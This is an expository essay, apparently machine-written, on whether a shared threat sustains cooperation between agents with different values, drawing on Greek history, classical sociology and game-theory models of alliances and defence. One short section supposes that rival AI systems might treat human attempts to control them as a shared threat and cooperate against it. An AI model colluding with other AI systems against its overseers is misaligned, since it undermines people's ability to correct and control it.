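# Whether a shared threat produces lasting cooperation between agents with different values

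## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

The question is whether agents who want different things can keep cooperating after the shared threat that brought them together has gone. The common-enemy effect is the hypothesis that agents cooperate more when something threatens them all. *From the Battle of Marathon* dates the start of a war between Athens and the island of Aegina to about 488 or 487 BC. When the Persian king Xerxes gathered an army to invade Greece, the Greeks who meant to resist agreed to end all their wars with each other. Herodotus, in the *Histories* (1920 translation), counted the war between Athens and Aegina as the greatest of these. Fifty years later the Athenians drove the Aeginetans off their island, wives and children included, as Thucydides recounts in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation).

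A shared threat is a danger to two or more agents at once, either from nature or from an opponent who chooses its actions. Agents have different values when they rank outcomes differently, so that they would disagree about what to do if the threat were gone. Cooperation is lasting when it continues after the threat that prompted it weakens or ends.

Researchers define the common-enemy effect slightly differently. In *Common-Enemy Effects*, a review of work from several disciplines, De Jaegher (2021) counts nature, individuals and groups as possible enemies. In *Network Disruption and the Common Enemy Effect*, Hoyer and De Jaegher reserve the term for people who work together against an opponent despite having little else in common. Their definition is closer to the hard case of agents with different values, since people who already share most of their goals have plenty of reasons to cooperate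 without an enemy.

### Three claims about shared threats

People often conflate three claims. The weakest is that a threat starts cooperation between agents who would not otherwise have cooperated. A stronger claim is that the threat sustains their cooperation for as long as the danger lasts. The strongest is that the cooperation continues after the threat has ended.

The Greek case supports the modest claim but provides little evidence for the bold one. After the Greeks repelled the Persians, their league held together only for a short time. Then its two leading powers, Athens and Sparta, quarrelled and eventually drew all the other Greeks into their war, according to the *History of the Peloponnesian War*. Both sides included Greeks who had revolted from the Persian king and Greeks who had helped him, so a city's record against Persia no longer determined which side it was on. Even before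 Athens expelled the Aeginetans from their island, it had forced them to surrender, pull down their walls, hand over their warships and pay tribute.

Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. An experiment that ends while the enemy is still present can show that a threat starts cooperation, and perhaps that it sustains it, but not what happens after the threat is gone. A federation that survives for centuries after its founding war doesn't prove the bold claim, because its members may have had other reasons to stay together, and nobody can observe how they would have fared without the war.

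### How a threat stops binding the allies

A threat may recede but could still return, so the allies keep some reason to cooperate, though they may disagree about how much to give up to guard against its return. The Persian threat to Greece was of this kind. The invasion failed but the empire survived, and Athens and Sparta stayed formally allied against it for some years. A threat's distance need not weaken the alliance. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904), thought a threat that loomed without turning into a fight was especially good at holding unlike parties together. His example was the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities in the third century BC, whose members kept reminding each other that enemies surrounded them while all those enemies were busy elsewhere.

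Defeating the enemy for good takes away the reason for the alliance and often leaves the winners something to divide, such as territory or offices. Simmel warned that complete victory is not always good for a group. He pointed to the United States, where the collapse of one major party had more than once led the other to break into hostile factions. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* explains that allies suppress their differences while the struggle lasts, and that those differences return when it ends.

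One ally may also become strong enough to handle the threat alone while the weaker ally still needs protection. The alliance may then break up, or it may continue on terms the stronger ally dictates, which can look like healthy cooperation from outside. An ally who sees this coming has a reason to worry well before it happens. So a finding about alliances after victory may not apply to an alliance in which one member no longer needs the others, even though in both cases the shared threat no longer gives every member a reason to cooperate.

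### Natural threats and strategic enemies

Unlike a flood, a strategic enemy studies the allies' defence, looks for its weakest place, and can treat the allies differently from one another. It can bribe one, threaten another, or offer one of them a separate peace, which ends the threat for that ally and makes it worse for the rest.

Simmel gives an example from the religious struggles of seventeenth-century England. Under James II and again under William and Mary, the government made friendly overtures to the Protestant groups outside the established church, and they repeatedly did not respond. Simmel argued that they had good reason, because the enemy's friendliness threatened their unity more than its hostility did. A partial concession would have tempted the less resolute members to compromise, and a struggling minority could not afford to lose its united front.

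An enemy's choice of target can also push allies to cooperate. If it always strikes the least defended point, no ally can safely leave the work to others, and each ally's effort becomes indispensable. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, model this and find that an intelligent attacker changes the defenders' behaviour, compared with a natural disaster, only under two conditions. The defenders must set up their defences first and in plain view, so that anyone who does not defend is exposed, and the attacker must be unable to commit to striking at random. If it could make that commitment, the defenders would lose this extra reason to cooperate.

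### What divergent values add

Allies with the same goals may drift apart once the danger has passed, but they have little to fear from each other. Allies with different values have reason to fear each other, because either may later use the soldiers and ships that protect it today for ends the other opposes.

The Greeks acted on this fear after the Persian invasion. The Spartans sent home an Athenian force that had come to help them, but kept their other allies, and said only that they no longer needed the Athenians. According to the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the real reason was suspicion, and the Athenians knew it. As soon as they got home, they gave up the alliance against Persia and joined Argos, an enemy of Sparta. The Athenians had a similar motive for expelling the Aeginetans from their island. They blamed the Aeginetans for bringing on the war with Sparta, but they also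 thought it safer to have Athenian settlers so close to the Peloponnese, where Sparta lay.

Not every disagreement among allies is this serious. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner, in *Folkways* (1906), used the term "antagonistic cooperation" for rivals who combine to serve a great common interest while suppressing their minor antagonisms. He considered it the most productive form of combination in advanced societies and noted that political parties practise it constantly. Much of the argument depends on the antagonisms being minor. In one of Sumner's examples, townspeople and nomads in the Sahara were enemies by caste and race, but the nomads had a continuing need for shelter and the townspeople had a continuing need for transport.

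Robert Walpole, a Whig, led the British government in the early eighteenth century. The extreme wing of his own party joined the Tories to bring his ministry down. Simmel observed that they did so because they hated the Tories so much that Walpole did not seem Whig enough to them. The two groups agreed on removing Walpole but disagreed sharply about what should come next.

### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard names for these situations. Suppose two towns share a river bank, and each decides whether to help with the defences. The table gives either town's payoff, in arbitrary units, depending on what both towns choose.

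| What the two towns do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| This town holds back, the other cooperates | 4 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| This town cooperates, the other holds back | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in what a town gets by holding back while its neighbour works, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a town does best by holding back whatever its neighbour does, since 4 beats 3 if the neighbour works and 1 beats 0 if it doesn't. Both towns therefore hold back and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the stag hunt, a town should cooperate if it expects its neighbour to cooperate, since 3 beats 2, but should still hold back if it expects its neighbour to do so. Mutual cooperation and mutual holding back are both stable, and trust decides which one occurs.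 With these figures, a town does better on average by cooperating if its neighbour is more likely than not to cooperate.

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, match each of the two games to one sort of threat. They assume that defence against a natural threat is worth the sum of everyone's efforts, so each player can benefit from the others' work without contributing, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Against an enemy, they assume the defence is worth only as much as the smallest effort (weakest-link defence), and the result is a stag hunt. An enemy therefore makes cooperation possible in their model but doesn't guarantee it. It also follows, they add, that even a benevolent government might prefer not to tell the public that a threat comes from nature rather than an enemy.

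In a repeated game, the same players meet over many rounds, and each can respond to what the other did in earlier ones. The continuation probability is the chance that they will face the same situation again in the next round. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the table, and suppose each town cooperates until the other holds back, then never cooperates again. A town that holds back gains 1 unit now and loses 2 in every later round. If the continuation probability is one third, there will be half a further round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain. Above one third, a town that cares only about its own payoff does better by cooperating.

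A shared threat can thus affect cooperation by changing the payoffs within a round and how likely the players are to need each other again. Both may change when the threat ends, and they may not favour cooperation afterwards.

### Sumner, Simmel and Coser

The idea that outside enemies produce peace within a group is much older than these models. Sumner divided the social world of early peoples into the in-group, the people someone counts as their own, and the out-groups, everyone else. He held that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside", because a group that quarrels internally fights badly. He thought that stronger and closer neighbours led to fiercer warfare and tighter discipline within the group.

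Taken literally, this implies that the peace should fade along with the war. But *Folkways* is mainly about custom, and it argues that people repeat an act because it meets a need, the repetition becomes habit, and the habit becomes a rule they follow because their ancestors did. If cooperation under threat becomes custom in this way, it could continue after the threat ends.

Sumner was writing about the members of one group. Two years earlier, Simmel had distinguished that case from one in which parties with no previous connection form a coalition because they discover they have the same enemy. The distinction matters because a coalition of strangers may have nothing to hold it together after a war, whereas the members of a nation still have laws and kinship.

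Simmel thought that some such coalitions do last. The Swiss united in their struggle against Austria and the Low Countries in their revolt against Spain, and both unions later developed interests unrelated to fighting. He thought the struggle had only triggered a unity already latent in the parties. Without such affinities, only the military purpose held allies together, and they separated afterwards, as the Greeks did after the war with Persia. He also expected more varied allies to share fewer interests, in the extreme case only self-preservation. This is a pessimistic forecast for agents with different values, but it is hard to test on his examples, because the best evidence that a latent unity existed is that the union lasted.

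He also thought that alliances for war are easy to form partly because they need not last. People accept allies with whom they have, and want, nothing in common when the fight is outside their own territory and everyone can go back to keeping their distance afterwards. If he was right, this freedom to separate makes the modest claim true in such cases and the bold one false.

Half a century later the American sociologist Lewis Coser tried, as he later recalled, to restate Simmel's chapter on conflict in light of later research. In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Coser (1956) agreed that conflict with some produces coalitions with others, even between hostile parties. He was more interested than his predecessors in what happens to the quarrels that a threat pushes aside. Groups in continual struggle tolerate little dissent, so they suppress disputes or expel the people who raise them.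 Suppressed grievances accumulate, and when a conflict does break out, it involves all of them at once. Looser groups, which let their members argue about many small things, are less likely to split along a single line. An alliance that silences its disagreements to stay united may therefore suffer a worse split later.

None of the three measured anything in the modern sense. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed empirical studies from four disciplines and found that examples of external conflict increasing internal cohesion were easy to find, but that the effect did not always occur and depended on several intervening conditions. Sociologists have since paid the subject less attention, according to *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), but economists have taken it up. Münster and Staal (2011), in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, reproduce Sumner's pattern in a formal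 model whose players divide their resources among production, fighting other groups and fighting within their own group. The players choose a high level of external conflict to keep peace within their own group. Simmel had suspected this, writing that it might be politically shrewd for a group to make sure it has enemies.

### Why the question now concerns AI systems

AI systems increasingly act as agents, and their goals may differ from those of the people who build them and from those of other AI systems. A danger to both humans and AI systems might give them a reason to cooperate, and it matters a great deal whether they would continue once the danger had passed. Human attempts to control AI systems might also be a shared threat to rival systems. Evidence about people only partly applies to these cases. Much of what Sumner and Coser described depends on loyalty, resentment and habit, which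 an AI system may lack, whereas the payoffs in the table apply to anything that pursues goals. The abilities of AI systems can also grow quickly, so the case in which one ally no longer needs help deserves more attention here than it gets in the older literature, where alliances usually end with victory.

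## How a threat changes the incentive to cooperate

Game theorists have several explanations for why a shared threat might lead self-interested players to cooperate, and these imply different outcomes when the threat ends. In a 2021 review of common-enemy effects, De Jaegher sorts the explanations into four groups.

The simplest explanation is that a threat makes each player's effort matter more. A defender who stays at home loses little in quiet times but may lose everything during an invasion. This gives the players a reason to cooperate even if they don't like each other, but only while the danger lasts.

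Contact with a rival group may also change how people feel about their own group, making them more willing to help it even when their material incentives stay the same. Most research on this effect is experimental. In *Unity through rivalry* (2026), for example, pairs of players cooperated more when they competed with other pairs, even though winning earned them no money. These feelings might outlast the threat, since the payoffs did not produce them.

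Other theorists treat an alliance as a coalition in a contest, a game in which players spend effort or resources to win a prize. In one common version, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, while in others the side that spends more wins outright. Allies join forces to beat a rival, though they may later fight each other over the prize. *The robustness of 'enemy-of-my-enemy-is-my-friend' alliances* (Rietzke and Roberson, 2013) models two players who face the same enemy on separate battlefields and form an alliance when one agrees to transfer resources to the other before the fighting. It compares allies who can make binding promises with allies who cannot. *External Threat and Collective Action* (Niou and Tan, 2005) models two rival groups whose members divide their resources between production and conflict. In this model, free riding, or benefiting from other people's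 efforts without contributing, can leave everyone in both groups better off, presumably because both sides then spend less on fighting.

The remaining strand formalises the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Some of its models describe networks of friendly and hostile relations, and others give players preferences about one another's welfare. Others rely on indirect reciprocity, in which a player's treatment of someone depends on how that person has treated third parties, so harming a common enemy can earn a stranger's goodwill.

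Most of the formal work on defence belongs to the strand about critical efforts, and a small example is enough to explain it.

### One danger and three kinds of defence

Two towns hold a territory that raiders threaten. Each town decides whether to defend it, and defending reduces a town's payoff by 4. If both defend, the territory is worth 6 to each of them, so each ends up with 2. If neither does, they lose the territory and get nothing. The table gives the payoffs under three assumptions about how the towns' efforts combine.

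| What the two towns do | Efforts add up | Both efforts necessary | One effort enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defend | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one defends | −1 for the defender, 3 for the other | −4 for the defender, 0 for the other | 2 for the defender, 6 for the other |
| Neither defends | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

When efforts add up, the towns face a prisoner's dilemma. Each effort gives both towns 3, but the town that makes it gives up 4, so defending leaves that town 1 worse off whatever its neighbour does. The neighbour gains 3 from the same effort, so both towns are better off if both defend than if neither does.

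When defence needs both towns' efforts, the towns face a stag hunt. A town that defends alone wastes its effort of 4, but a town that abandons a defending neighbour also loses the territory. If the neighbour defends with probability p, a town that defends has an expected payoff of 6p − 4, and a town that holds back gets 0. Defending is the better choice only if the neighbour is more than two-thirds likely to defend too.

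When one town's effort is enough, a town that defends gets 2 for certain, and a town that holds back gets 6 if its neighbour defends. Holding back is better if the neighbour is more than one-third likely to defend. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. It has stable outcomes in which one town defends and the other holds back, but the towns may not agree on which should defend. If each defends one time in three, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, but both hold back four times in nine and lose a territory that either could have saved alone.

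In this last version neither town needs the other, as when an ally becomes able to handle the threat by itself. A second defender now adds nothing. Cheng, Deck and Kim (2025), in *Collective Action and Intra-Group Conflict*, study rivals in a similar position, who face a common threat and expect to compete afterwards. In the theory they test, one rival may remove the threat alone or each may do half the work. A player who expects to fight its partner later has another reason to let the partner do the work.

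The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the distinction behind the table's three columns in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it may instead equal the smallest contribution or the largest. The danger and the payoff from a joint defence are the same in all three columns, but the incentive to cooperate differs because the efforts combine differently.

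### How heavier attacks change the game

A threat can also move the towns from one column to another as it grows or weakens. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* (De Jaegher, 2019) models two players who each guard one side of a common territory. Attackers strike sides at random and sometimes hit the same side more than once. Suppose the towns lose everything if a raid hits an undefended side.

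If there is one raid and only one town defends, the raid has an even chance of hitting the defended side and failing. The expected benefit of a lone defence is therefore half of 6, or 3, and the payoffs are the same as in the column where efforts add up. With two raids, the undefended side escapes only one time in four, so the expected benefit of a lone defence falls to 1.5. A town that abandons a defending neighbour then loses 4.5, which is more than the 4 it saves by staying at home, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

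The next table repeats the calculation for increasing numbers of raids. The last two columns show how likely the neighbour must be to defend before a town should defend too, first when an effort costs 4 and then when it costs 2.

| Random raids | Gain from defending if the neighbour does not | Gain from defending if the neighbour does | Confidence required, cost 4 | Confidence required, cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
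| 1 | 3 | 3 | Defending never pays | None: defending always pays |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 72% | 28% |
| Very many | Almost 0 | Almost 6 | 67% | 33% |

When effort costs 4, more raids make cooperation easier. In a single round, the towns cannot sustain joint defence against one raid but can against two, and they need less trust with each additional raid. This common-enemy effect also works in reverse. As the raids become fewer, the towns need more trust, and when only one remains, they have no reason to cooperate in that round.

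The example also shows how an enemy who aims differs from a natural danger. If the attacker can see which side is undefended and strike there, one raid has the same effect as a very large number of random ones, because the undefended side never escapes. De Jaegher and Hoyer point out that a common enemy therefore has an incentive to attack at random, as a natural threat would. In later work, however, they found that an intelligent attacker can also make joint defence less likely than a natural threat would, even when joint defence would be best for the players as a whole. In other cases, the attacker leads them to defend jointly when they would be better off overall not doing so.

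### When danger discourages cooperation

The last column of the table contradicts the common-enemy effect. When an effort costs 2, each town should defend against a single raid whatever its neighbour is likely to do. Against two raids, it should defend only if the neighbour is at least 17% likely to do so, and against very many raids, at least 33%. Both towns may still defend against repeated raids, but they may also both surrender, which couldn't happen with a single raid.

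The common-enemy hypothesis, which predicts that a shared threat encourages cooperation, comes from research on by-product mutualism. In this kind of cooperation, organisms act in their own interests and benefit others incidentally. Biologists have long suggested that harsh environments encourage it. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, show that harshness has two opposite effects on the incentive to cooperate. The "boomerang effect" strengthens it, because an animal that deserts a cooperating partner suffers more from its own desertion. The "sucker effect" weakens it, because an animal that cooperates alone achieves less. Earlier arguments for the hypothesis considered only the boomerang effect.

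Both effects come from strong complementarity, meaning that each effort is worth much more when the other player also makes one. Which effect matters depends on the cost of effort. If the cost is high, no town would defend alone, so making a lone defence less useful does no harm. But making desertion worse for the deserter can create a reason to cooperate where none existed. If the cost is low, a town would defend with or without its neighbour, so the only effect more danger can have is to make a lone defence pointless. In this example the dividing line is a cost of 3, half of what a successful defence is worth to each town. De Jaegher calls the discouraging result a "deterrence effect", meaning that danger deters cooperation rather than attackers.

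The problem largely disappears when the efforts are weaker complements. Suppose the towns lose half the territory's value, instead of all of it, when one side falls. One random raid then makes each effort worth 1.5, and very many raids make it worth 3, whatever the neighbour does. More danger increases the incentive to defend, both alone and together.

These results treat the number of attacks as given. In *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, De Jaegher (2017) lets the attacker choose that number, which weakens the case for the common-enemy effect. The effect then survives only when the defenders' efforts are the weakest complements, while the discouraging effect still appears when efforts are strong complements and the cost of cooperation is low. In *Harsh environments and the evolution of multi-player cooperation*, De Jaegher (2017) found that in groups of more than two,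 at intermediate costs, cooperation first becomes more likely and then less likely as conditions get harsher. A group facing such costs might cooperate more when an extreme danger eases somewhat.

### Partners who value the defence differently

So far the towns have been identical. One simple way for allies' values to differ is for one to care more than the other about what they are defending. Suppose a fully defended territory is worth 9.6 to one town and 2.4 to the other, so the total is still 12. Making an effort again subtracts 4 from a town's payoff.

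When efforts add up, a single effort gives the first town 4.8, so it defends alone. The second town would gain only 1.2 by making an effort too, so it leaves the defence to the first. If the danger then grows until the defence needs both towns, the first can no longer accomplish anything alone, and the second still won't give up 4 to gain 2.4. As a result, neither town defends.

De Jaegher found that large differences between partners reverse the earlier pattern. Danger then discourages cooperation when contributing is a heavy burden and encourages it when the burden is light, because a partner who had been leaving the work to the other now has a reason to join in. The same reversal can occur when the burden is heavier for one partner than the other. When partners differ only in ability, a severe enough danger can cancel the difference, because the stronger partner's effort alone also becomes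 useless.

The town that values the territory more could solve the problem by paying its neighbour. In the example, a payment of 2 would be enough, and both would gain. The players in De Jaegher's model cannot make such payments. Real allies can, but if the payment is due only after the danger has passed, the recipient must believe that the payer will keep its promise.

### Larger alliances

A threat to a large alliance may weaken just enough that the alliance can do without one member. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) studies groups that benefit only if a minimum number of members contribute. In such a group, a member's effort matters only when the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short.

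In a group of seven with the same cost of 4 and benefit of 6, universal contribution is stable if the defence needs all seven, because anyone who stopped would lose the benefit. This requires a great deal of trust, since contributing is worthwhile only if each of the other members is at least about 93% likely to contribute. If the defence needs only six, universal contribution is no longer stable, because any member can safely stop as long as the others contribute. The group can't settle at a lower rate of contribution either. Even at the most favourable rate, a member has only about a 40% chance of making the difference, which is too low to justify a cost of two-thirds of the benefit. The same reasoning rules out cooperation for every requirement from two to six. Cooperation returns only when one contributor is enough, and then each member contributes about 7% of the time.

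This explains how a harder task can produce more cooperation than an easier one. The explanation depends on De Jaegher's assumption that players meet at random and cannot agree in advance on who will contribute. Real alliances can sometimes make such agreements. If an alliance could name its six defenders, each would have a reason to turn up, although the alliance would have to decide which member to excuse.

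Hoyer and De Jaegher model players who use resources to build links with each other while an enemy tries to disrupt the network. When links take a lot of resources to build, the enemy can stabilize an efficient network that would otherwise have broken up, but an enemy can also cause a network to fall apart.

### Repeated defence under a fading threat

These results all concern a single decision, or players who meet new partners each time. Allies usually face the same danger together more than once, and this repetition can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma.

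Suppose, as before, that the two identical towns' efforts add up and that one refusal to defend ends cooperation for good. A town that holds back gets 3 this round instead of 2, then 0 instead of 2 in every later round. The weight of later rounds depends on the continuation probability, here the chance that the threat will persist into the next round, and on the discount factor, which is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. If x is the product of the two, continued cooperation is worth 2 + 2x + 2x² + …, or 2/(1 − x), while holding back is worth 3. Cooperation can therefore survive only if x is at least one third.

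With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat must be at least about 37% likely to persist for the towns to sustain cooperation. At 50%, cooperation is worth about 3.6, which is more than the 3 a town can take by holding back. At 30%, it is worth about 2.7, so each town does better by taking 3 and letting the arrangement collapse. Cooperation then ends because the towns expect to need each other less in future, even though this round's raid does as much damage as any before it. Above 37%, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, since two towns that expect each other to hold back will both do so however likely the threat is to persist.

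A known end date is worse for cooperation. Suppose both towns know that the raiders will come exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither town has any future cooperation to lose, so neither defends. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they know that holding back then won't change what happens in the tenth, and neither defends in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never starts, a result game theorists call unravelling.

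A threat that fades on a foreseeable schedule has the same result as one with a fixed end date. Suppose both towns know that the threat's chance of persisting will fall below 37% in the fifth year and stay there, making cooperation impossible from then on. With no later cooperation to lose, neither town has a reason to cooperate in the fourth year, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in each earlier year. The towns can cooperate for a while only if the decline surprises them or they don't know when it will come.

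Two features of the situation can prevent this. First, if the defence needs both towns' efforts, joint defence is already stable within a single round, and two towns that trust each other can keep it up through the last raid. Second, the towns may share some other benefit that they would lose by betraying each other. Suppose they also trade, that the trade will continue indefinitely whether or not the raiders come, and that a betrayed town would refuse to trade again. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future trade is worth nine times its value in one round. A trade worth only 0.12 per round to each town would therefore outweigh the gain of 1 from holding back, even if the raids were certain to stop tomorrow. Simmel thought successful unions developed other shared interests after their wars, and these could prevent betrayal in the same way, provided they exist before the threat ends.

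Cooperation also unravels only if the players are certain that everyone is selfish. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even a small chance of facing a genuinely cooperative partner can make selfish players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that both know will end, because each wants to keep a reputation for cooperating.

### Defending others to deter the next attack

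*Reputation and Cooperation in Defense* (Hugh-Jones and Zultan, 2012) applies this idea to a whole group's reputation with an attacker. In the model, a few groups are cohesive, and their members always help each other, perhaps because they are relatives or depend on each other in other ways. Members of all other groups are selfish. The attacker cannot tell the two kinds of group apart. It strikes a random member, and another random member can help the victim, which reduces the attacker's gain. How much the helper loses by helping varies from one attack to the next, and only the helper knows the amount. After each attack, the attacker can stay or move on to another group, but it can attack the same group only a limited number of times.

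If the limit is high enough, the attacker leaves after seeing one member help another, because the group might be cohesive and there are easier targets elsewhere. If it sees a member refuse to help, it knows the group is selfish and stays until it reaches the limit. Nobody then helps again, because helping can no longer drive the attacker away. A selfish member therefore helps to avoid being a victim later.

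A selfish member will sacrifice no more to help than it expects to lose from the future attacks that helping would prevent. Each attack takes an amount A from its victim, and each of the group's N members is equally likely to be the victim, so a member's expected loss per attack is A/N, discounted more heavily the later the attack comes. Suppose a group has ten members, each attack takes 10 from its victim, the discount factor is 0.9 and there can be at most ten attacks. A member should be willing to sacrifice up to about 5.5 to help during the first attack. If the attacker keeps returning although members have always helped, this maximum falls to about 3.7 in the fifth attack, 0.9 in the ninth and zero in the tenth. A known end date still removes the incentive to help in the last round, but it no longer prevents cooperation in the first.

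Helping can even take more from the helper than it gives the victim, because the helper's aim is to get rid of the attacker. Cohesive groups can also be extremely rare, as long as defenders can see whether earlier victims received help. *Reputation and Cooperation in Defence* (Hugh-Jones and Zultan, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, covers the case where they cannot. Help can then still deter the attacker, but only if selfish groups help rarely enough for it to be convincing. When one group in four is cohesive, helping must be worthwhile for selfish members less than a third of the time. When one in a hundred is cohesive, the limit is about 9%.

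In the model, selfish people also have a reason to cooperate in matters unrelated to defence. If a potential attacker watches how a group's members treat each other before deciding whether to start a war, the members may cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma to look united. But if each expects the others not to cooperate, none of them will. Hugh-Jones and Zultan derive the testable prediction that people under threat should become both more helpful and more sensitive to whether others are helping.

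This account suggests that allies with different values will hide their disagreements while an enemy may be watching, and that the first open breach will do unusual damage. They may go on cooperating after an attack has ended if they think the attacker could return. Hugh-Jones and Zultan interpret the response to the English riots of August 2011 this way. People whom the riots had not personally threatened formed vigilante groups, and hundreds of volunteers came to clean up the damaged streets, which may have signalled to rioters that these communities would resist. The volunteers may simply have wanted to help their neighbours, and the two motives would lead to different behaviour once nobody expected another riot.

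## Why allies plan for the end of the threat

The defence games leave out what allies may do to each other after a victory. Agents who expect to quarrel afterwards may put less effort into the war, refuse to join an alliance that could win it, or attack a partner while they still have the advantage.

### Two allies, an enemy and a prize

Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, asked whether two players who expect to fight each other after winning would want an alliance. Coalition theorists had usually assumed that two players get at least as much together as they would separately, which should hold if Ronald Coase was right that people bargain until they reach an efficient agreement. Mancur Olson, however, argued that free riding makes groups less efficient as they grow. Esteban and Sákovics sided with Olson, at least for players who cannot make binding agreements.

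*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) sets out a version of its model for an experiment, and the arithmetic is simplest there. Two allies fight an enemy for a prize of 450. All three choose their efforts at the same time, and each unit of effort reduces that player's payoff by 1. The alliance's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

Suppose the allies will split the prize equally, so victory is worth 225 to each. Call their joint effort X and the enemy's effort Y. The allies win with probability X/(X + Y), and one more unit of effort from either of them raises that probability by about Y/(X + Y)². An ally stops adding effort when one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only 1, which happens when 225Y = (X + Y)². The enemy would keep the whole 450, so the same reasoning gives 450X = (X + Y)². Both equations hold only if Y is twice X, so the allies win one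 time in three. Substituting Y = 2X into the enemy's equation gives 450X = 9X², so the allies put in 50 between them and the enemy puts in 100.

If the allies will fight each other for the prize after defeating the enemy, the value of victory to them depends on that last fight. If each ally spends z, one more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by about 1/(4z), so each stops when 450/(4z) = 1, at an effort of 112.5. Each ally has an even chance of winning 450, which is worth 225, but spends half of that on the fight, so defeating the enemy is worth only 112.5 to each. The allies' equation becomes 112.5Y = (X + Y)², while the enemy's stays the same. Y must then be four times X, so the allies win one time in five. They spend 18 between them, and the enemy spends 72.

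The next table adds two cases for comparison. In the first, the allies can bind themselves to a level of effort as well as to an equal split, so they act as a single player. In the second, there is no alliance, and all three players fight for the prize at once.

| | Allies' joint effort | Enemy's effort | Chance that the enemy loses | Allies' joint payoff | Enemy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
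| Allies act as one player | 112.5 | 112.5 | 1 in 2 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Allies split the prize but choose their own efforts | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 | 100 | 200 |
| Allies fight over the prize | 18 | 72 | 1 in 5 | 27 | 288 |
| No alliance | 200 | 100 | 2 in 3 | 100 | 50 |

Free riding lowers the allies' chance of winning from a half to a third, and the expected quarrel lowers it further to a fifth. Both help the enemy, which gets 50 when it faces two separate opponents and 288 when they are allies who expect to fight each other later. Each of those allies gets 13.5, compared with 50 for fighting alone, so two self-interested players would refuse the alliance. If they were guaranteed an equal split, each would still get only 50, the same as for fighting alone.

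In the original model, each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, but the pattern is similar. With three equally strong players and a prize worth 1, each player expects a payoff of 0.22 if all three fight separately. If two of them ally, each ally expects about 0.15 and the outsider about 0.41. When Esteban and Sákovics varied the players' strengths, they found no case in which two players both wanted to ally, and an alliance always benefited the outsider.

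These results depend on the assumption that joining forces doesn't make the allies more effective. Esteban and Sákovics note that alliances do form in earlier models where the players' efforts are fixed in advance and two players together are stronger than the sum of their separate strengths. In their own earlier work, alliances could form when the partners could share the gains without fighting, at least if the third player was much weaker than the two combined.

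The enemy in this contest can only keep the allies from winning something, whereas a real enemy may take what they already have. Suppose defeat would also take 112.5 from each ally. Winning would then make a difference of 225 to each, even if they expected to fight each other afterwards, and they would again spend 50 against the enemy's 100. A dangerous enough enemy can therefore offset the effect of an expected quarrel on how hard the allies fight. As the threat to what they already have shrinks, the quarrel affects their effort more.

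### Allies whose aims partly agree

Allies with different values may still prefer a partner's victory to an enemy's. In Esteban and Sákovics's model, an ally gets a payoff of 1 if its own aim prevails, 0 if the enemy's does, and something in between if its partner's does. The table uses their formulas for three equally strong players.

| Value to an ally of its partner's aim | Ally's expected payoff with an alliance | Its expected payoff without one |
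|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The alliance makes both partners worse off unless their aims are identical. Because they have postponed their quarrel, they still have to settle it after defeating the outsider, so each partner gains less from victory and makes less effort. The outsider does best when the partners disagree most.

This is discouraging for agents with different values, but the loss can be small. When each partner values the other's aim at 0.9, the alliance reduces each partner's payoff by less than 2% of the prize. The model leaves out advantages such as shared intelligence or a joint command, which could easily be worth more than that. The case against an alliance is much stronger when the partners have nothing in common except the enemy.

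### Coalitions that can survive their own victory

The loser of the contest gets nothing but survives. In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a harsher situation, in which losers are eliminated permanently. Each faction has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half the total power can eliminate everyone else without any loss to itself, and the survivors may then do the same to each other. Each faction wants above all to survive and, if it does, to get as large a share of the gains as possible. The survivors divide the gains in proportion to their power. Factions cannot make binding promises.

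A faction choosing its partners must therefore consider what they will do next. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is able and willing to turn on the rest once outsiders are gone. A single faction is self-enforcing because it has no partners to turn on. A larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group within it has more than half the coalition's power.

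Suppose three factions have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two together have more than half the total of 12 and could remove the third. But the stronger member of the pair would then have more than half of the remaining power and would remove its partner. Faction 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and faction 4 refuses to join faction 5. Every pair includes a faction that refuses, so all three survive without trusting each other.

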